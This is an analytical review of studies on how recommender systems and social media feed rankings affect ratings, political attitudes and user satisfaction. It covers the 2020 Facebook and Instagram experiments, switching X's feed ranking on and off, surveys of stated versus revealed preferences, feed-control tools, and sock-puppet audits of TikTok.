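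### How a displayed rating contaminates the data

Suppose θ is the rating someone would give with no number on the screen, d is the displayed prediction, and k is the strength of the pull. A simple model of the rating they report is

y = θ + k(d − θ)

With θ = 3, d = 4.5 and k = 0.35, the person reports 3.525. The system's prediction was wrong by 1.5 stars, but the recorded error is only 0.975, so the system looks about a third more accurate than it is. If it then corrects its prediction by a fraction η of the recorded error, the prediction becomes

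d + η(y − d) = d + η(1 − k)(θ − d)

The correction is 65% as large as it would have been with an honest rating. If the same person kept rating similar items, the prediction would still reach 3, only more slowly. But people usually rate a film once, so the inflated 3.525 stays in the data, and the system uses it to predict what similar viewers will like.

Adomavicius and colleagues call this preference pollution. It makes estimate drift harder to detect, because the evidence that should reveal a wrong estimate has already shifted toward that estimate.

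The outcome is different if the prediction also changes the person's taste. Suppose each rating moves the prediction a tenth of the way toward the taste, and the taste a twentieth of the way toward the prediction. If the prediction starts at 4.5 and the taste at 3, they converge on 3.5. The prediction becomes accurate partly because it has changed the taste. No experiment has yet shown which of these cases is closer to reality. Adomavicius and colleagues note that little research has checked whether the bias lasts even a day or a week, or whether it builds up as a system retrains.

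A designer who knew k could recover θ by solving the first equation. In the joke experiment, however, the link between the altered prediction and the rating was strong for some people and absent or slightly reversed for others. If someone with k = 0 reports 3.525, a correction that assumes k = 0.35 changes it to 3 and introduces an error of about half a star. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) therefore calls correction after the fact "very problematic" and recommends preventing the bias when the site collects the rating. The group tested seven ways of displaying a prediction to prevent the bias. Graphical displays weakened it, but no display removed it.

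### Chronological feeds during the 2020 election

Political opinions are the best-studied case of possible change outside the laboratory. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen, consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, newest post first, from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The other participants kept their ranked feeds.

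The chronological feed greatly reduced the time people spent on both platforms, but it did not significantly change their political knowledge, their positions on issues or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel about their own party than about the other one. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 51st. The survey answers reflected about six weeks of treatment on average, half the length of the experiment.

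The null result is hard to interpret because the chronological feed changed many things at once. People saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Some of these changes might increase hostility and others reduce it, so their effects could cancel out. Two companion experiments on Facebook made narrower changes in the same months. One removed reshared posts, and the other showed people less content from like-minded sources. Neither changed affective polarization by as much as 0.03 standard deviations.

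### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that these changes altered the ranked feed that served as the experiment's control, and that the 2023 paper had not reported them. Using a different Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day and overlapped with the experiment. They argued that readers of the 2023 paper might wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation.

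Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content, as a share of the total, than the chronological feed. That is about 59 untrustworthy posts in the ranked feed for every 100 in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the study, the ranked feed would have had about 78 without them (59 / 0.76). It would still have had less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference would have been roughly half as large. This estimate is rough because the two datasets use different definitions of untrustworthy content. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that a surge of election misinformation could mean the changes had a larger effect than 24%.

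The original researchers replied in a letter published with the critique. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Courthouse News reported that the study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, told *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The journal's editor in chief, Holden Thorp, decided that the paper needed no correction but that readers should know about the concerns, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

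The critique mainly concerns what people saw and does not establish that their attitudes changed, but it does limit the comparison. The experiment tested a chronological feed against a ranking that Meta had partly redesigned to be less inflammatory, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect. If Meta's ordinary ranking is more inflammatory, removing it might have had an effect that this experiment could not show.

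### Switching X's algorithm on and off

People who give up a ranked feed have usually had it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could also study people switching to a ranked feed, because in 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. About a quarter of their participants were already using the chronological feed. The researchers recruited active US users through a survey company, independently of X, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents, including about 1,200 who had started on the chronological feed.

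| Final survey or account data | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities shared with Republicans (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

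Switching the ranking on moved a combined index of policy views and opinions on current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index by 0.017 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero but clearly different from the −0.12 expected from a full reversal. Neither switch changed partisanship or affective polarization.

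Opinions shifted in the same direction as the content of the ranked feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in that feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations 58% less common. The effect on opinions seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

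Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lack of effect from switching the algorithm off to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds later contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched, though this estimate comes from a small subsample. Because a chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, some of the algorithm's influence remains after the user turns it off. This feedback operates through a list the user controls, and it would continue even if the system stopped updating its weights.

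The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The rise in anti-Zelensky sentiment was twice the rise in the share of people following any conservative account, so new follows might sustain only part of the change. The researchers also infer persistence from a different group, the users who had been on the ranked feed before the study, rather than switching the ranking on and then off for one group to see whether the new opinions lasted. People who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently. The result held after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but the adjustment could not account for unrecorded traits, such as a stronger wish to control what one sees.

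X has since replaced the ranking system it used in 2023, so these numbers can't be applied to its current feed.

### Slanted videos and hostile posts

Other researchers have chosen the content themselves instead of testing a platform's own ranking. A team from Princeton, Harvard, MIT and other institutions ran four experiments, published in *PNAS* in 2025, with nearly 9,000 people on a video site built to resemble YouTube. The site's recommendations favoured one side of a political issue to imitate a filter bubble. Short exposure to these recommendations had only limited effects on polarisation. This is good evidence against the idea that a few one-sided recommendations quickly radicalise people. The experiments did not test what happens when a system learns about a viewer over months, or when the viewer subscribes to the channels it suggests.

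An experiment that made a narrower change found a clearer effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which later appeared in *Science*, describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 consenting X users. A browser extension identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down in each person's feed. People who saw fewer of these posts came to feel warmer toward the other party, and those who saw more came to feel colder. Seeing the posts also made people immediately angrier and sadder. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the researchers compared the shift in polarization to about three years of ordinary change in the United States.

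The reranking had no significant effect on how often people reposted or favourited posts, so a platform that tracked only those measures would not detect the change in how its users felt.

### Why the results differ

Whether people were already used to ranked feeds explains the differing results better than the length of the experiments. The reranking experiment found an effect in ten days, while the Facebook and Instagram experiment found none in a much longer period. Most Facebook participants had used ranked feeds for years, so their experience resembles that of the X users who switched the ranking off, and neither group's attitudes changed noticeably. Facebook has no obvious equivalent of the X users who switched the ranking on, because few people on Facebook had used it without ranking.

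The results also depend on what the treatment changes. The reranking experiment moved one kind of post that is likely to provoke hostility and left the rest of the feed mostly alone. Switching between ranked and chronological feeds makes many changes at once, and these differ by platform. If X's 2023 ranking had promoted both sides equally, the average shift might have been close to zero even if many individuals had changed.

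Whether a study finds an effect can also depend on which outcome it measures. In the X experiment, opinions on current issues moved but feelings about the parties did not, while in the reranking experiment, feelings moved within days. An older Facebook experiment, described in *Social Media and Polarization Slides* (2024), nudged people toward liberal or conservative news outlets. The outlets' slant had no detectable effect on political opinions, but news from the other side reduced affective polarization. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues are more malleable than deeper political identities, which may take much longer to shift. The reranking and Facebook results show that opinions don't always move faster than feelings. A more likely explanation is that new content changes whichever opinions or feelings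 it addresses. For example, posts about Ukraine would affect views on Ukraine, and insults would affect feelings about the people giving or receiving them.

Labels such as "polarization" can hide these differences. As Gauthier and colleagues note, a 2018 experiment found that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. Its polarization index combined several measures, one of which asked how often people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party's view. Leaving Facebook changes what news people see. Without that question, the effect is about half as large and no longer significant at the 5% level. The measures of feelings toward the parties showed no significant change.

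None of these platform experiments measured taste as the mathematical models define it, such as whether people came to like cooking videos more. The laboratory studies came closer, but participants answered questions only about single items, and only in the minutes afterwards. Showing both groups the same videos after the experiment would measure taste more directly, but the sleep campaign did not include this test.

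### From weeks to years

A null result after six weeks is weak evidence about slow change. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 a year. If Facebook's ranking had caused all of that rise at a steady rate, people without the ranked feed would have been only 0.003 standard deviations less polarized than everyone else after six weeks, a tenth of what Guess and colleagues could detect. The experiment would have had to run for about 15 months to detect the difference.

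Facebook's ranking cannot really be responsible for the whole rise, because the rise began decades before social media existed and other countries show no consistent increase. The calculation shows only that the experiment could not have ruled out that possibility.

The null result does exclude large, fast effects. Imagine that a feed eventually moves an attitude by 0.3 standard deviations, covering half of the remaining distance in each period of h weeks. After t weeks the effect is

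0.3 × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

For the same final effect, the effect after six weeks is 0.19 if h is four weeks and 0.012 if h is two years. Guess and colleagues would easily have found the first but would have missed the second.

These experiments also change the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends keep their usual feeds and go on posting as before. If ranking affects people partly by changing what their friends believe or what politicians find it worthwhile to say, that influence reaches both the treatment and control groups. Comparing the groups would not measure it, even in a longer experiment with the same design.

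A quick effect isn't reliable evidence of lasting drift either. If ten days of reranked posts produce three years' worth of ordinary change, a year at that pace would produce about 110 years' worth. The effect must eventually level off or fade, and a ten-day study can't show when. The three-year comparison describes the size of the shift, not how long it lasts. The evidence from behaviour is mixed. The effects of Spotify's podcast lists shrank soon after the test ended, while the sleep-reminder campaign changed late-night use for two months.

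The figures in the X table suggest that the ranking may have most of its effect early and then keep people's opinions roughly where they are. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed held views close to those of people who had been on it all along. Anti-Zelensky sentiment, for example, was 40.9% in the first group and 41.0% in the second. If opinions kept moving by 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, they would shift by almost 0.9 standard deviations in a year, and the established users should have been far more conservative than the newcomers. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so they may also have started with different opinions, and the close match could be a coincidence.

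## Surveys comparing what users want with what they are shown

A feed can be a poor match for what people want even if it never changes their tastes. Researchers measure this mismatch by asking users about the items a system selected for them, or about their values and interests in general, and comparing the answers with the feed.

### Two selves on one account

A platform could misjudge its users even if its only aim were to make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can happen, using a model in which each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while the reflective self decides whether to open the app and when to leave. In the model, the user's real interests are those of the reflective self. Kleinberg and his coauthors compare the user to a party guest who finishes a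 bowl of potato chips, because the host can't tell from the empty bowl whether to refill it or move it out of reach.

Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self while that self is still interested. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, and then the user goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

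A visit therefore has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user keeps watching only while the impulsive self is hooked. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the two parts gives

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W = 1. The table compares a starting feed with three hypothetical changes to it.

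| Version of the feed | v | q | p | Items watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Padded, like a long tutorial where a short one would do | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

An A/B test that measured only viewing would show the same result for all three changes, since each raises viewing by 60%. But making the feed interesting for longer raises the benefit by 60%, while making it harder to stop watching cuts the benefit by 60%.

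If p rises to 5/6, the user watches ten items and gets no benefit. Beyond that point the benefit would be negative, and the reflective self foresees this and stops opening the app. As the platform made its feed more moreish, viewing would climb steadily to ten items and then drop to zero.

Surveys can separate some of these cases. Users of the more moreish feed would say that they watched eight items but had wanted to stop after five. Users of the padded feed would report no such gap, because they do want to watch all eight. A survey of satisfaction after each visit would detect the padding, provided the platform compared different versions of the feed. Comparing long and short visits to the same version can mislead. On the more moreish feed, longer visits bring slightly more benefit on average, because the reflective self has often stayed interested during them.

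### What Twitter users said about their tweets

The model shows that engagement can be misleading, but not how often it is. Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the gap between what users want and what they are shown on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

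| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with chronological tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |

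Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets to unranked ones, but the ranking did worse on political tweets. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform. That increase is much weaker evidence of what people want if part of it comes from political posts they would rather not see.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked one. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The new feed contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side as the ranked feed did. Ranking by stated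 preference could therefore show people more of the views they already hold.

On a real platform, making the feed less hostile may not increase posts from people's own side as much. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to choose from. Many tweets also had the same score, and when the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

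In a later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked about values instead of individual posts. They surveyed 715 US users on 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and compared the answers with posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to reflect their values, but posts that the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the conflict appeared mainly in replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the researchers think the algorithm learned more from them than from more common actions.

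X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed in response that angry replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait". He said X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, and that this had reduced the problem by an order of magnitude. In the weights X published in August, a predicted reply still counted ten times as much as a predicted like.

Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes the result as drift, with the feed moving further from users' values as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. The study is observational and used feeds from September and October 2024. It is good evidence of a gap between feeds and users' values, but weak evidence that the gap grew as the system learned, because a ranking that favours replies could produce the same gap on a user's first day.

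### Training on snap decisions

If the gap comes from impulsive behaviour, systems trained on quick reactions should predict what users want less accurately than systems trained on considered choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* using the tendency to favour recommendations from people of one's own race and gender, a bias that many people would not endorse.

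In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a review and the name of a supposed recommender, which the researchers assigned at random to suggest a race and gender. To create time pressure, they gave some people five minutes to choose, with a clock counting down in milliseconds. They gave the others 15 minutes and told them this was plenty. People favoured recommenders from their own group by 3.1 percentage points when rushed and 1.4 points when not.

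The researchers trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, then had both rank films for the same set of people. The algorithm trained on rushed choices placed recommendations from a user's own group 2.7 positions higher than the others, while the one trained on unrushed choices placed them about one position higher. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found a similar difference between the algorithms, at 3.3 positions for rushed choices and 1.9 for unrushed ones.

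The evidence from the algorithms is more consistent than that from the choices. In the first experiment, the difference between 3.1 and 1.4 points is probably small enough to be due to chance. In the second, the men showed no statistically significant favouritism in either condition. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and can reveal a bias too small to detect in the raw data. A ranking can also turn a small difference in predicted clicks into a large difference in position.

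The researchers then looked at Facebook. In a survey, people reported thinking more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to react to. The researchers therefore expected more bias in News Feed, which ranks posts, than in People You May Know, which suggests friends. Among 662 US users, News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even when the user had expressed the same interest in seeing them. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions shown to 436 of these users. The researchers found the same pattern among Hindu and Muslim users in India.

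This fits the theory, but the two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them. The researchers also measured preferences differently, asking users how much they wanted to see each post but only how familiar they were with each suggested friend. The laboratory experiments isolate the effect of haste better, though with a much simpler algorithm.

Milli and colleagues found that ranking Twitter posts by users' considered answers reduced exposure to the other political side. This complicates the idea that reflection makes people more open to others. On reflection, people may endorse favouring their own party but not favouring their own race in film recommendations.

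### Telling the system what you want

A platform can use survey answers directly in its ranking. It trains a model to predict how a user would answer a question such as "Do you want more posts like this?", then adds that prediction to the score alongside the predicted likes and replies. Getting enough answers is difficult. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) review this approach in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* and note that platforms can ask about only a few items, that the questions are tiring, and that answers about one post are hard to apply to others.

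Feedback buttons let users tell a platform what they want, but only if they know the buttons exist. In a survey for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), only about 56% of US adults who had used YouTube knew of its "Not interested" button. Of those who knew, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations.

On TikTok, the equivalent button works but its effect may not last. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts that showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting over 200 videos. They then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts, so that they could try different actions from the same starting point. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others watched the videos on the topic and marked each one "Not interested". Both methods reduced the topic's share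 of the feed, and the button usually reduced it more. (A user can reach the button only through the share menu or by holding a finger on the video.)

In the last stage, some of the copies began watching the topic again. Many of their feeds soon filled with it, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. It would be the right response for a user who had changed their mind, but it would undo all the earlier requests of someone trying to avoid betting videos who watched a few in a weak moment. The system seems to let recent viewing outweigh past use of the button, and the log does not show which kind of user is watching.

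Newer controls store the user's wishes separately from what the system infers. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users a plain-language list of their inferred interests and lets them add or remove entries. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it, which Meta also uses on Facebook. A language model proposes interests based on recent activity, and the system keeps only those with enough support in the user's own history. Entries the user adds need no such support, and the user's edits override later inferences.

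An ordinary feed might never show painting videos to someone who has never watched one. If that person adds "painting", CLEAR searches for painting videos, temporarily raises their scores and can reserve a few of the top positions for them. It also tracks how many the user has seen, to avoid flooding the feed. None of this directly changes the recommender's learned weights. The user's responses to the videos go into the usual training data, so the weights change only in response to the user's behaviour.

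In a randomised test, Guo and colleagues removed parts of this process one after another and measured the share of newly added interests that appeared in the feed the same day. Removing the dedicated search lowered the share by 13.7 percentage points, removing the reserved positions lowered it by 11.1 points, and removing the raised scores lowered it by 8.7 points, although these figures depend on the order of removal. The edits therefore change what people see, but the test did not measure whether people were happier with the result.

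Smaller studies have asked users about satisfaction. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) uses a language model to judge how well each item fits a request such as "funny and witty but not mean", and combines that judgement with a conventional recommender. Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd tested it and reported feeling more in control and more satisfied than with traditional controls. People who built their own feeds in *Bonsai* (2025) wanted to see which preference had brought in each post and to adjust their feeds while browsing. The study of *PILOT* (2025), a similar system on the social network Bluesky, also found that how useful a control was depended on whether people could check what it had recorded and done.

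Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave X users sliders for 19 values to reorder their feeds. Participants recognised their reordered feed 72.6% of the time when they had adjusted one value and 61.5% when they had adjusted several. The new order was uncorrelated with X's own, which the researchers take as a sign that current rankings do not reflect what users want. That conclusion goes a little too far, because people also choose posts for their topic, timeliness or author, which the sliders do not cover.

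### Choosing between algorithms

Users could also choose a whole algorithm instead of adjusting one. Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues studied this on MovieLens in *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (2015) and found that people tended to try several algorithms before settling on one. Such a choice protects users only if they can tell which algorithm serves them better, and nobody has an independent measure of that on a film site.

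Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, avoided this problem by recommending lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. Schleef first measured how 284 participants felt about risk, to calculate what each lottery was worth to each person. One algorithm ranked lotteries by their value to the participant. The other, the "platform" algorithm, favoured lotteries that the participant would like but that were cheap to pay out. Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds and were told only their names, "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

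The platform algorithm cost participants an average of $0.70 a round in expected winnings. Allowing for their attitudes to risk, the loss was equivalent to $0.57. Participants then received $1, which they could keep or spend on improving their chance of getting a particular algorithm for ten more rounds. On average, they spent $0.14 more on the better algorithm than on the worse one, and the amount was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

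The prices in the experiment weaken that conclusion. Without paying, participants had a 50% chance of getting each algorithm. Raising the chance of getting their preferred one to 100% cost the full dollar but gained them only half the difference in value between the two, so paying was worthwhile only if that difference exceeded $2. The difference never did, and as Schleef notes, participants would have maximised their earnings by paying nothing. Even people who judged both algorithms perfectly might therefore have shown no link between what they stood to gain and what they paid. A lower price would better test whether they could tell the algorithms apart.

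### When behaviour is the better guide

People's stated preferences can also be inaccurate. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that people may give survey answers meant to please the surveyor. Someone may also ask for more documentaries because they want to be a person who watches them, then find them a chore. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking 20 young adults to design a news feed for a fictional person. Participants considered these feeds higher in quality and more satisfying than one built for engagement. But people may make more high-minded choices for a fictional reader than for themselves. The study also can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers interviewed only people who had one.

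Stated wishes can go out of date too. In CLEAR, an inferred interest can expire when the user's activity no longer supports it, but one the user added stays until they remove it. A person who asked for wedding ideas may have to remember to withdraw the request after the wedding. Stated wishes can also be vague. When someone asks for posts that are not "mean", a language model has to guess which posts they would consider mean, so the system is still estimating what they want.

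Behaviour often matches what people say. Users rated about 88.5% of the interests that CLEAR displayed as accurate, although the system had inferred most of them from their activity. On Facebook, the posts people said they wanted to see tended to rank higher in News Feed. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly the best a platform can do for users if none of its content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

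The study of strategic clicking found that people also act deliberately to steer their feeds, not just on impulse, though the system can infer the wrong preferences from what they do.

Behaviour can also reveal interests that people would not have thought to list. Someone who watches several woodworking videos to the end may be glad to find woodworking in their profile. Asking people to confirm an inferred interest combines evidence from their behaviour with their own report, but their answer is not independent of the inference they were shown. In the anchoring experiments, a displayed prediction pulled people's ratings toward it, and a displayed interest might do the same. The 88.5% figure also doesn't account for interests that CLEAR missed. In a separate test of its language model, about 81% of the first ten interests it proposed were right, but the paper's combined accuracy score implies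 that those ten covered only around a quarter of the interests that users had confirmed or supplied.

None of these surveys followed the same people's wishes and feeds for long enough to measure drift. Repeating them would help, but a shrinking gap between wishes and feeds could have more than one explanation. Suppose a user wants equal amounts of news and cooking, and the feed is 73% news. If a survey a year later finds that the feed matches the user's wishes, the system may have corrected its estimate and returned to an even split, or the feed may still be 73% news and the user has come to want that.

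## What outside audits and published code reveal

A user whose feed has gone from half news to three-quarters news can see that it changed but not why. The system may have overreacted to a few clicks, the company may have changed a setting, or an election may have filled the platform with news. Outsiders trying to identify the cause face three kinds of opacity.

One kind of opacity is secrecy. Companies keep ranking weights, experiments and training data private, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because spammers could exploit them. A company can end this secrecy by publishing the information.

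Another is that nobody can read a reason off the learned weights of a large model. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun argues that decisions at X are moving beyond the understanding of even its own engineers. Gregor Wiedemann makes a related point in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute. Earlier code contained visible preferences, such as one for Elon Musk's posts, but any bias in the newer system would come from what the model learned from engagement. (Wiedemann also asserts that the model favours right-wing extremist content. That is an inference from how people react to such posts, since the published code can't confirm it.)

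Users never see what the system left out. When someone opens the feed on X, the software starts from about 1,700 candidate posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Users also cannot see the feed that would have followed a different click. Publishing the code does little about this, so someone has to compare what different accounts are shown.

### Ways of looking in from outside

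Most audits rely on automated test accounts, or sock puppets, which researchers program to search, watch and scroll. The researchers know everything the account did and what the platform served in return, so they can vary one thing at a time. For *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of colonial content on YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, the researchers ran the accounts on machines inside the country, set the browser's language to Kyrgyz and used each account only once, so that no run could affect the next.

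The weak point of these audits is how the accounts behave. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) calls accounts that follow fixed rules "flat" and proposes letting a language model operate them. That should make their behaviour more varied, though a language model imitating a teenage football fan could be as unlike real teenagers as a script is.

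Researchers can also ask people to donate their viewing histories, or recruit a panel whose browsing they record. These records come from real users, but Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that they contain what people watched, not what the platform recommended. The records also don't show what the same people would have watched without recommendations. Heavy viewers of extreme content are also rare and unlikely to volunteer. A browser extension that records the feed, like the one Milli and colleagues used on Twitter, can capture the recommendations but not what people would have chosen without them.

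Counterfactual accounts combine the two approaches. Researchers copy a real person's history into several accounts and then make the accounts behave differently.

A platform's own records could fill many of the remaining gaps, because they can show what each person saw and which experiments they were in. European law gives vetted researchers access to some non-public data. Bekavac and Mayer note that the law neither names source code nor excludes it. They also note that the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. Researchers with access still depend on the company. In 2020, for example, Meta's emergency changes to Facebook's ranking altered the control feed in a study that academics were running with Meta's help.

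### TikTok accounts that ended up with cooking

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) measured drift directly with 68 test accounts. The researchers ran 64 of them through US servers in September 2025. Each of these had an interest in one polarising topic (the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics) and took one side. Cooking was the neutral topic for comparison.

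To give an account its interests, the software searched TikTok for phrases about the topic. It used the language model GPT-4.1 to check, from each video's description and audio transcript, whether the video matched the account's topic and side. The account watched 25 matching videos to the end and liked and bookmarked them all. After waiting a day, it spent up to an hour a day on the For You feed for 15 days. It continued to watch, like and bookmark every matching video, did the same with every cooking video, and skipped everything else after a second or two.

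Half of the 64 accounts started with 25 cooking videos and then 25 on their polarising topic. The others started with the polarising topic alone, but still liked any cooking video the feed offered.

Pecher and colleagues define drift as a gradual change in the make-up of the feed. Preference-aligned drift is a change in the ratio of videos that match the account's interests, cooking included, to unrelated videos. Polarisation-topic drift is a change in the balance between the polarising topic and cooking. With P polarising videos and N cooking videos, a balance that runs from 1 (all polarising) to −1 (all cooking) is

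(P − N) / (P + N)

Suppose a feed of 100 videos contains 60 on politics, 20 on cooking and 20 on neither. Matching videos make up 80% of the feed, and the balance is 0.5. A week later, the feed contains 20 on politics, 60 on cooking and 20 on neither. Matching videos still make up 80%, but the balance is now −0.5, so the feed has undergone a large polarisation-topic drift and no preference-aligned drift.

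Among the accounts that started with both interests, matching videos quickly rose to around 70% of the feed. Almost all of these videos were about cooking, although the accounts had watched as many videos on the polarising topic as on cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the polarising topic after the third day made very little difference.

For the accounts that started with only a polarising topic, the result depended on the topic. Each row of the table covers eight accounts.

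| Topic | Videos on the topic in 15 days | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | Grew rapidly after the first day, and cooking never overtook it |
| Flat earth | 735 | Grew at first, until cooking took over after five days |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few at the start, then more and more cooking |
| Climate change | 6 | Almost none at any time |

On the politics accounts, matching videos reached roughly 60% to 80% of the feed. That figure includes cooking videos, which count as matching under the audit's definition and made up about 25% of all videos. The balance between politics and cooking then stayed stable, so the accounts showed strong preference-aligned drift but no polarisation-topic drift. Matching videos fell to about 20% twice, near the end of the third and sixth days, which the researchers interpret as the system exploring other interests.

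Pecher and colleagues describe a "neutralising effect" on the three topics they associate with misinformation. TikTok may well hold back sensitive subjects, but the results don't suggest that it singled out false claims. The six climate videos are the total for accounts on both sides, including those seeking calls for climate action. Accounts that started with flat-earth videos continued to get mostly pro-flat-earth videos when the subject came up. Those that started with debunking videos got an average of only eight videos on the subject in 15 days.

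The researchers argue that popularity can't fully explain the difference, because the top hashtags for vaccines and for US politics have similar numbers of uses. But a hashtag's total uses are a poor measure of how many new and appealing videos were available on TikTok that September.

Much of the drift may come from how the accounts behaved. They liked every cooking video they were shown, which could prompt the system to recommend more, while a topic that seldom appeared could get few new likes. The news-and-cooking feed shifted in the same way. Another group of accounts that skipped cooking videos would have helped show whether TikTok was suppressing vaccination videos or responding to the likes.

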